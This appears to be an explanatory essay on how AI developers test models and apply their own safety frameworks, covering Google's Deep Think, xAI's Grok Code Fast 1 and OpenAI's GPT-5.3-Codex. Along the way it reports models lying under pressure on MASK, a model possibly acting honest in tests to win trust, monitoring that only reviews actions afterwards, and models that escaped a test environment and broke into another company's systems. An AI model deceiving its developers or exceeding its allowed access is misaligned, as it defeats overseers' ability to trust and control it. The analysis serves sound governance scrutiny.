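A developer can run the right tests on the wrong version of a model. On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers had days to evaluate a model called o3.

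According to the report, OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints that it then developed further, rather than on the final models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing.

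Testing early can be reasonable, because testers who get a nearly finished model a month before launch may learn more than testers who get the finished one on the last day. If the limit on a test of dangerous ability is 100 and the remaining training is very unlikely to add more than 20 points, the developer can safely skip a second test when the checkpoint scores 60, but not when it scores 90. The developer needs to have estimated in advance how much the remaining training could raise the score, and calling the checkpoint "nearly identical" to the final model doesn't provide that estimate.

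The GPT-4o update is a reason to be cautious about that phrase. OpenAI made HH through post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, and this was enough to produce a fault that users noticed within hours. A checkpoint from before the last round of post-training could therefore be close to the final model in its knowledge of chemistry, for example, but differ in how readily it agrees with people or refuses a request. Early test results may still hold for the final model's abilities but not for its behaviour.

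Outsiders have complained about similar gaps between the tested and released versions of other OpenAI models. Zvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the test data OpenAI published for o1 did not reflect the version it had released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its reasoning benchmark, said that the public model was materially different and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use. The public version also ran with less computing power than the one the foundation had tested, so a mismatch doesn't always make the released model more dangerous than the test suggested, but someone has to check whether it does.

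One way to handle this is to limit how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes such limits, called "drift bounds", and a model that exceeds them would automatically go back for testing. The proposal is for future models that learn continuously from their users, but it would suit a series of ordinary updates just as well, for the same reason that a baseline fixed at the last fully evaluated model would. However, the developer has to decide which differences to measure. OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy in April 2025, so a drift limit built on its existing tests would probably have let HH through.

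## New versions released on an earlier evaluation: Gemini and GPT-4.1

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends several minutes on a hard question and explores several hypotheses in parallel. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google published no safety results with the upgrade and, when asked, first pointed to its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with new safety results and said that the upgraded Deep Think used this model.

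OpenAI did evaluate the GPT-4o version it released, but did not test it for sycophancy. The dispute over Deep Think is whether Google needed a new evaluation and whether it had one by 12 February.

### The week before Gemini 3.1 Pro

In its launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google described the update as a "major upgrade" to a reasoning mode. Subscribers to AI Ultra, a plan that cost $250 a month according to 9to5Google (2025), could use it that day. The same day, Google also offered Deep Think for the first time through its API (the interface through which other software uses a model), to selected researchers, engineers and companies. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a *Model Evaluation* (2026) for the upgrade, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and physics but included no safety tests.

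The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

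According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the gain in capability didn't trigger its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon. Zvi was glad Google had run the tests, but he called both the delay and the claim that the tests were optional unacceptable. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who complained that companies that publish nothing get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks get scrutiny.

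### What Google's framework required

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one, it sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) was in force that February. Its trigger for later versions was "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To find out whether a version meets this trigger, Google runs capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, which cover reasoning among other areas.

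The upgrade seems to meet that condition, since Google called it major and described its score on a reasoning test as unprecedented. But Google could argue otherwise, because the framework doesn't require it to repeat the steps of an assessment if an earlier one "is still appropriate", which is roughly what its spokesperson first claimed. The framework also sets no deadline for assessing a later version. Google promises to assess risks "both before and after deployment", but commits to a review before release only for models that have reached a critical level.

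Google also did not promise the public a safety report for every version. The framework's disclosure section mainly concerns telling governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. The missing system card therefore did not in itself breach the framework, but failing to assess the new version would have, unless the earlier assessment still applied.

### The previous Deep Think as a baseline

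Gallagher compared the upgrade with Gemini 3 Pro running without Deep Think, which makes the gain look larger than it was. The previous Deep Think had scored 45.1% on the same test when Google released it to subscribers in December 2025, as Doshi (2025) wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Google's published scores for the two modes and their underlying models are below. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, and its scores are for answers given without tools.

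| System | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Deep Think, December 2025 | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | – |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | 48.4% |

February's Deep Think scored 39.5 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than December's version and 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison between the two Deep Think versions may be slightly off, because the December score involved running code and Google didn't say whether the February score did. On Humanity's Last Exam, Deep Think gained only 7.4 points between the two versions.

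The gain is smaller still on a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives that model a score of 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 153 for Google's November 2025 model. Someone at Google could have looked at such an average and sincerely concluded that little had changed. But the score on one of the hardest reasoning tests had nearly doubled. Because the framework covers new capabilities as well as overall performance, the gain is still material, though smaller against the fairer baseline.

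### Was it an unannounced model?

Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on "an entirely new model", and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Her evidence was that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, a week later. That alone is fairly weak evidence, since a company can release two unrelated products in the same month, but Google later supplied better evidence.

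Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to the previous week's Deep Think results. By July 2026, Google had also renamed the mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page says the mode is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and lists the 84.6% score under "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026". The same column includes a 3455 rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and 50.5% on a physics benchmark. Google had published both scores on 12 February, so the column appears to show the original results under a new name.

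The sizes of the gains also fit this. In November 2025, a preview of Deep Think added 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, at about 100 times the cost, according to Zvi's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. February's Deep Think mode would have had to add 53.5 points if it still used Gemini 3 Pro, but only 7.5 if it used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The mode therefore very likely ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or a closely related model. The description "entirely new" is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data. The spokesperson may have meant that Deep Think belonged to the Gemini 3 Pro family. That would make the first reply less misleading about the model's origins, but it wouldn't show that tests of the November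 version applied to the February one.

Google could settle the matter with server records showing which checkpoint answered users between 12 and 19 February and which one its evaluators tested. If users were getting the November weights of Gemini 3 Pro, Gallagher is wrong. Someone could also challenge her inference by reaching 84.6% with those weights and February's method of running them.

For safety, the dates of the tests matter more than the model's name. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that it had fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, "focusing on Deep Think mode", and gave results "as of February, 2026" without saying when it ran the tests. If Google finished them by 11 February, subscribers received a tested system and only the report was a week late. If it began them after launch, it released the upgrade based on evidence about an older version. Google's statement that the tests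 confirmed the model "was safe to launch" suggests that it finished them before launch, but isn't explicit.

The results were mostly reassuring, since the new model reached none of Google's critical levels. They also differed from the old ones in ways that a reader of the November report couldn't have known:

- In cybersecurity, the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro. Both passed the alert threshold.
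- On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, it averaged 1.27 against its predecessor's 1.04. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.
- On three tests of situational awareness (how well a model can work out and use facts about its own circumstances), it succeeded almost every time. No earlier model had solved them consistently.

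The Deep Think mode added little danger in cybersecurity. Once Google accounted for running costs, the model did considerably worse with the mode than without it. So most of the cybersecurity change that needed checking came from the new underlying model, which Google hadn't mentioned on 12 February.

### "Experimental" and "not frontier"

Google had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone as an "experimental" model. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because it was experimental, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, considered the model arguably the most capable that any company had released.

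A Google spokesperson first defended the release on 2 April by saying that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro beforehand and that the documentation was on its way. A week later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that there was still no model card. By then the public had been using the model for 15 days. Google also didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing.

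British parliamentarians later signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. PauseAI's background paper to the letter gives the same timeline. Google had promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities", but the quoted words set no deadline. A company could therefore argue that a model card published in April honoured a promise about a model released in March. The parliamentarians' reading seems closer to the purpose of the promise, because a report published weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. The letter supports a charge of late reporting, but nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests.

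OpenAI relied on a different label in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model. This reasoning can be sound, since a cheaper and weaker model may add no new risk if the company has already assessed and released a more capable one. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests only for models "covered by the Framework", as the Future of Life Institute put it in a comparison of company policies. If OpenAI decides that a model isn't covered and publishes no report, outsiders have trouble checking that decision. A short published comparison between GPT-4.1 and the last assessed model would have let readers judge OpenAI's claim without a full system card.

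Fortune noted that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, earlier that year, weeks before publishing the system card describing its risks.

### How the choice of label decides the duty

These cases can be compared by asking whether the duty to test or report would change if the developer labeled the release differently but the model and its users stayed the same. If so, the duty depends on a label the developer chooses.

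Gemini 2.5 Pro fails this test by Google's own account. The model was open to everyone, and Google said it had not published a model card because the model was experimental. That label described how finished Google thought the product was, which gives little indication of how many people could misuse it.

In February 2026, Google published only benchmark scores for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A week later, it published safety results for the model inside that system, under the name Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comes close to a real trial of the test, but the two releases also differed in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro was released to many more people, and Google had an extra week to write up its results.

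There is no evidence that Google chose the name to avoid a review. It had assessed Deep Think separately before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covered an earlier version of the mode, and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the company's own analysis raised new safety questions about it. In November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that Google would give the first Gemini 3 version of the mode to safety testers before subscribers, and said the company needed extra time for evaluations. Google therefore had no settled practice of exempting modes, which makes deliberate avoidance less likely but also makes it harder to see why Google released the February upgrade, with a much larger gain, without any safety results.

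A rule that treats modes and models differently will get harder to apply. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* reported that the ordinary model, on its highest setting, behaves like a "mini version" of Deep Think. Whether anyone checks what a system can do shouldn't depend on its name or setting. Governments face the same difficulty when they have to define in law what counts as a new model.

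### The case against testing every variant

Developers make many versions of a model, and some differ only in speed or tone. A full assessment can involve outside experts and weeks of work, and repeating it for each version would take people away from the versions most likely to be dangerous. Google therefore uses what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will stay below the critical level. It also tests again when it detects a significant jump in capability.

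This is a reasonable way to save work while the buffer lasts. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google had no buffer in that area when it upgraded Deep Think. Its evaluators evidently saw this, since they did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's first reply to The Midas Project, that the old evaluations applied, was therefore weakest for cybersecurity, where the old results were most worrying.

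Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered another defence when people still thought the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to pay could already build a system around an existing model that did better than Deep Think. He therefore thought developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per problem, and that if they did this for the original model, releasing a mode like Deep Think would add little new risk.

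Zvi replied that if Google's method was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a method from the start, and if the method was better, it needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 well is much of the difficulty, so selling a ready-made mode gives a malicious user something new. Brown's proposal still seems right for updates that change only how long the model runs, and it would make it less important whether an update counts as a new mode or a new model. It doesn't excuse the February release, because that release also changed the model.

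The sensible compromise is to run a short check on every version, whatever its name, and a full assessment only when the check finds something. As an invented example, suppose a developer makes 20 versions a year, a full assessment takes ten staff-weeks, and a check that compares versions takes half a staff-week. Assessing every version in full would take 200 staff-weeks. Checking all 20 and fully assessing the three that had changed most would take 40.

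### Google's revised rule

Google moved partly in this direction on 17 April 2026, two months after the Deep Think upgrade. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google checks for material changes in capability when a round of post-training ends, comparing the new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, not with the previous release. When testing for dangerous abilities, Google now also aims to account for the computing power a model uses to answer, as Brown had urged.

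The revision also narrowed the trigger. Version 3.0 required a further assessment whenever a model's performance increased materially. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks, a concern that version 3.0 gave only as the explanation for its rule. The new wording makes it much easier to defend Google's February position that a large gain in capability didn't trigger the framework. No source shows that the dispute prompted the change, and the added condition does spare Google from assessing a model's bioweapon risks just because it got better at, say, translation.

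Google now also counts versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, though it promises additional testing of new versions. It may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the risk. The researchers Google invited to try Deep Think through the API might fit that description, but AI Ultra subscribers presumably wouldn't, since anyone can subscribe for $250 a month.

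## Disputes over whether a threshold applied: Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 20 August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. Six days later it reported that Grok Code Fast 1, a new coding model, had lied on 71.9% of the questions, but released the model anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without adding a safeguard that critics said the classification required.

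Google's critics had to infer from benchmark scores that Deep Think needed a new evaluation. xAI and OpenAI, by contrast, published the unfavorable results themselves. The disputes are about whether the companies' own rules applied to those results.

### How MASK separates lying from error

A false statement from a model may be a mistake rather than a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and its belief with the truth. The model is mistaken if its belief differs from the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and is intended to make the listener accept the statement. The paper defines a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood.

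The test has 1,500 questions, 1,000 of them public. For each one, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check whether the model's belief is consistent. Another language model reduces each answer to a definite claim, and a program compares the claims.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, includes one of MASK's questions. The model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers no when asked plainly but tells the tourist yes, it has lied. If it answers yes both times, it is misinformed but honest. If it tells the tourist that the zoo is full of surprises, it has evaded the question, which MASK doesn't count as lying.

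The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies, so a model with a rate of 49% may be honest on less than 51% of them. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14%, and was evasive or had no settled belief on the rest, according to the AI Lab Watch post.

The measure is also somewhat noisy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. xAI's limit was also fairly lenient, since eight of the ten early-2025 models that Ren and colleagues listed had dishonesty rates below 50%, and the lowest rate was 26.6%.

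### The rule and the coding model

xAI's first attempt at a framework was a draft from February 2025. xAI meant it for future models that it had not yet begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the condition for deployment is "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The company's reasoning was that a tendency to deceive may make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system.

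That sentence contains no exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the 71.9% but concludes that the results do "not currently pose serious concerns", because xAI intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, summarised this as a claim that the threshold didn't apply. That goes a little further than xAI did, because the card never mentions the threshold.

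Some of xAI's explanation is reasonable. MASK mostly tests conversation about facts, and xAI ran it without the tools that the model uses for coding. Grok Code Fast 1 was also less capable than its predecessor, Grok 4, so its dishonesty could do less damage. It solved 22.5% of the challenges in CyBench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI also suggested that its safety training may have raised the dishonesty rate by teaching the model to answer any request without a clear criminal intent. If so, the model was probably lying because its instructions pushed it to, which is less alarming than lying in pursuit of some aim of its own.

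But in the same card, xAI wrote that customers could use the model for general chat through its API, and gave this as its reason for running the test. Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer who lets a model work unattended relies on its report of which tests it ran and whether they passed. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts through software tools than when it only talks.

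xAI could have based a better defence on the last section of its framework, where it accepts that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the danger a benchmark has revealed. Its example is giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous hacking skills. xAI could have argued that a cheap coding tool was another such case and set out the benefits, but the card does not compare them with the danger.

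Judging by the published text, this looks like a breach of the threshold, unless xAI made the comparison privately. In that case the clause would permit the release, but it also makes the threshold much weaker, because xAI can do the weighing itself without publishing it. When AI Lab Watch reposted its criticism on Substack, it noted that xAI had not replied.

AI Lab Watch also thinks the threshold was nearly worthless. A model with hidden aims might behave honestly in tests so that its developer would trust it, and MASK can't distinguish that from real honesty. If this is right, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 may have added little danger. But this is a weak defense of xAI, because a company that stops trusting its test can replace it before the next release, and xAI had chosen this one less than a week earlier.

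### The later Grok models

xAI kept reporting MASK results. The rates below come from its model cards, except those for Grok 4 Fast, which come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in the catalogue of models that Microsoft offers its customers.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
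| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by one percentage point, with a dishonesty rate of 49% in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Gallagher mislabels this figure an "honesty rate". On 1,000 questions, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from the limit. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit by almost 22 points, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

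Grok 4 Fast may be a second case of a model over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes it as a faster relative of Grok 4 that can skip reasoning when a customer wants quick answers. By Microsoft's figures, it lied on 63% of the questions in that mode. xAI didn't present Grok 4 Fast as a coding model, so the coding explanation doesn't apply to this result. The rule didn't specify whether a model with two modes had to pass in both.

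The improvement in April 2026 is hard to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, alongside 43% for Grok 4. xAI had already reported 43% for Grok 4 in November, so it may not have rerun the older model on the modified version.

By then the threshold had also acquired some legal force. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with California's new law on frontier AI, kept both the 50% limit and the clause about benefits. Six months later, xAI (2026) dropped the number. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 requires the company to find a model's risks acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There is a case for this amendment, since the old threshold was poor. But outsiders could use the written number to tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed, and they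 can't check an overall judgment in the same way. xAI still measures honesty, and an August changelog in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to the MASK result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in its November 2025 system card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

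Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that a High rating in cybersecurity requires tighter security and help for people who defend computer systems, as well as the safeguards against misuse and misaligned models described earlier. The dispute concerns the safeguards against a misaligned model, which apply when staff use the model heavily for internal research. They guard against a model that deceives its developers or works against them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

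The case against OpenAI has four premises:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
2. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.
3. OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale.
4. OpenAI didn't have safeguards of the required standard.

OpenAI accepts the first premise. It hasn't publicly contested the third, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a large-scale system that monitors all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. OpenAI comes close to conceding the fourth. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them in progress. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

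The dispute therefore depends mostly on the second premise. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cyber ability needed these safeguards internally. It said it had meant to require them only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions of the framework.

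That makes sense as a policy, because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage against its developer. It has found less support as a reading of the existing text. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. These readers were all critics of OpenAI, and Gallagher's group, The Midas Project, made the complaint. But OpenAI conceded much of their point when it said that the text could give the impression they had formed.

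The Midas Project added that even if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. OpenAI drafted this rule in April 2025, expected to need it by November, and announced its interpretation in the document accompanying the launch.

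### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's reading clears the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex also lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Without a threshold, OpenAI would not have had to conclude at any score that the safeguards were required.

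Other results in the card are mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model simulated attacks that require planning over many stages, and it solved none of them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI said the model's results on simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

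It is reasonable to conclude from this that the model probably lacked the autonomy needed for a sustained campaign, but much harder to conclude that OpenAI had ruled out that level of autonomy.

OpenAI had three cybersecurity tests and regarded passing all of them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, completing 12 of 15 simulated network attacks where its predecessor had completed eight. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but would apply the rating because it couldn't rule it out. It took the opposite approach when it was unsure about autonomy, assuming that the model didn't have it.

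OpenAI's note was a reinterpretation, in the sense used earlier. OpenAI complied with its framework if its reading is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy. If either condition fails, and the third and fourth premises hold, it breached the framework. No source shows that OpenAI adopted the reading to release the model on time, and its open discussion of the gap is some evidence against that.

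### What California's law adds

Until 2026, a company that broke a promise of this kind mainly risked embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January of that year, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The Midas Project said OpenAI's release may have violated the law. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

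SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their frameworks say. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when it needs to. But a company can't ignore a plan it has published and amend it later. If OpenAI had rewritten the disputed passage in January, as SB 53 allows, the complaint would have had little basis.

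It is less clear which document the duty to follow a published framework covers. Nolan wrote in February that the commitments in dispute were legally binding in California, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's separate governance framework covers what California requires. If the rule on misaligned models appeared only in the voluntary document, breaking the rule wouldn't necessarily violate the duty, though a false statement about compliance might still be illegal.

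Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is 730,000 times as large. A company could owe more if a court found several violations, and a finding that it had misled the public might harm it more than the fine. Even so, the fines alone would give a company of that size little reason to delay a launch.

The California Attorney General's office said in February that it was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. When Nolan returned to the dispute in July, she reported no enforcement action. There may have been a confidential inquiry, but five months after the complaint there was no public ruling on what the disputed passage meant.

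Grok Code Fast 1 came out four months before SB 53 took effect. If xAI had released it in February 2026, the company would have exceeded a limit in the framework it wrote for the law, and a regulator would have had to decide how much the clause about benefits excuses.

### Who decides what a rule covers

In both cases, the company bound by the rule also decided what it covered, and did so when it had a finished model to sell. xAI relied on its prediction of how customers would use Grok Code Fast 1, and OpenAI relied on its judgment of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone. Outsiders couldn't check either assessment before release.

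A company may judge in good faith whether a threshold applies and still err more often towards deciding that it doesn't. The people deciding know what the model can earn and who is waiting for it, but they can only estimate the danger. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, as saying that its old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

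xAI's judgement is easier to check later than OpenAI's. xAI can count how many requests to Grok Code Fast 1 concern programming, and it could have promised to publish that share after a month and withdraw general access if the share was low. It could also have restricted the model to coding products at the start, which would have made its prediction true. OpenAI had no equivalent figure to publish, because it didn't yet know how to measure long-range autonomy.

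Both companies disclosed the facts that got them into trouble. If a company suffers for publishing the 71.9% figure while its competitor publishes nothing, the next company may leave the number out, which is a good reason to require the same disclosure from every company.

### When nobody can measure the condition

Suppose a rule requires safeguards only if a model has abilities *H* and *A*, and nobody has a reliable test for *A*. If *A* counts as absent until someone demonstrates it, the rule may never apply, however capable models become. The company is best placed to build the test, but without one it avoids paying for the safeguards. It would have a reason to build the test if *A* counted as present until the company showed otherwise.

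Weak tests provide less reassurance than people tend to assume. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let *m* be the chance that the test misses it. If the test never gives false alarms, the probability that a model has the ability even though the test found nothing is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

In an invented example where *p* = 20%, a negative result from a rough proxy that misses the ability half the time reduces the probability to about 11%, while one from a good test that misses it once in a hundred reduces it to 0.25%. If the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss, they are worth having whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. The company can therefore reasonably do without them after the good test, but after the rough proxy the expected loss is still about $222 million, so finding no evidence of the ability is a poor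 reason to skip them.

The assumption can also become outdated during a delay. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its more recent models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston told Nolan that such a model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The incident involved other models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February. But if a company waits for proof of autonomy, an accident may be what provides it.

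Counting an unmeasured condition as met has drawbacks too. In the example, eight out of nine models that pass the rough proxy lack the ability, but the company pays for safeguards on all of them. This would burden small developers most. Critics can always think of a danger that nobody knows how to measure, and a rule that treated every such danger as real would stop all releases. The default should therefore cover only conditions that the rule names, and the company should say in advance what evidence would show that a condition isn't met. A company that writes its own framework could respond to this default by deleting the condition along with the safeguard, which SB 53 would allow.

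OpenAI could probably have tolerated the limits that the disputed safeguard would have placed on GPT-5.3-Codex. The safeguard concerns large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could still have sold the model to programmers. Its own staff would have had to use the model in smaller numbers, or under monitoring that could stop a dangerous action before it took effect, until OpenAI had a test for autonomy that it trusted.

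## Changing the rule before it binds: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if it couldn't protect its models well enough in time. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise for most circumstances. xAI and OpenAI had kept their rules and argued about what the rules covered. Anthropic instead changed the text of its policy, following the procedure the policy provides, and published its reasons.

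Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, and at least three took effect shortly before or after a moment when the old wording mattered. Amendments like these break no rules, but a release rule can't restrain a company that is free to rewrite it just before it applies.

### If-then commitments and the power to amend them

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments, which required certain protections if a model could do something dangerous. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

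Anthropic settled many details of the policy in advance. It had to test its models at least every three months, use tests named beforehand, and leave a sixfold margin in effective compute between a tested model and the danger threshold.

Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The policy requires no minimum notice, so the public may learn of a change on the day it takes effect.

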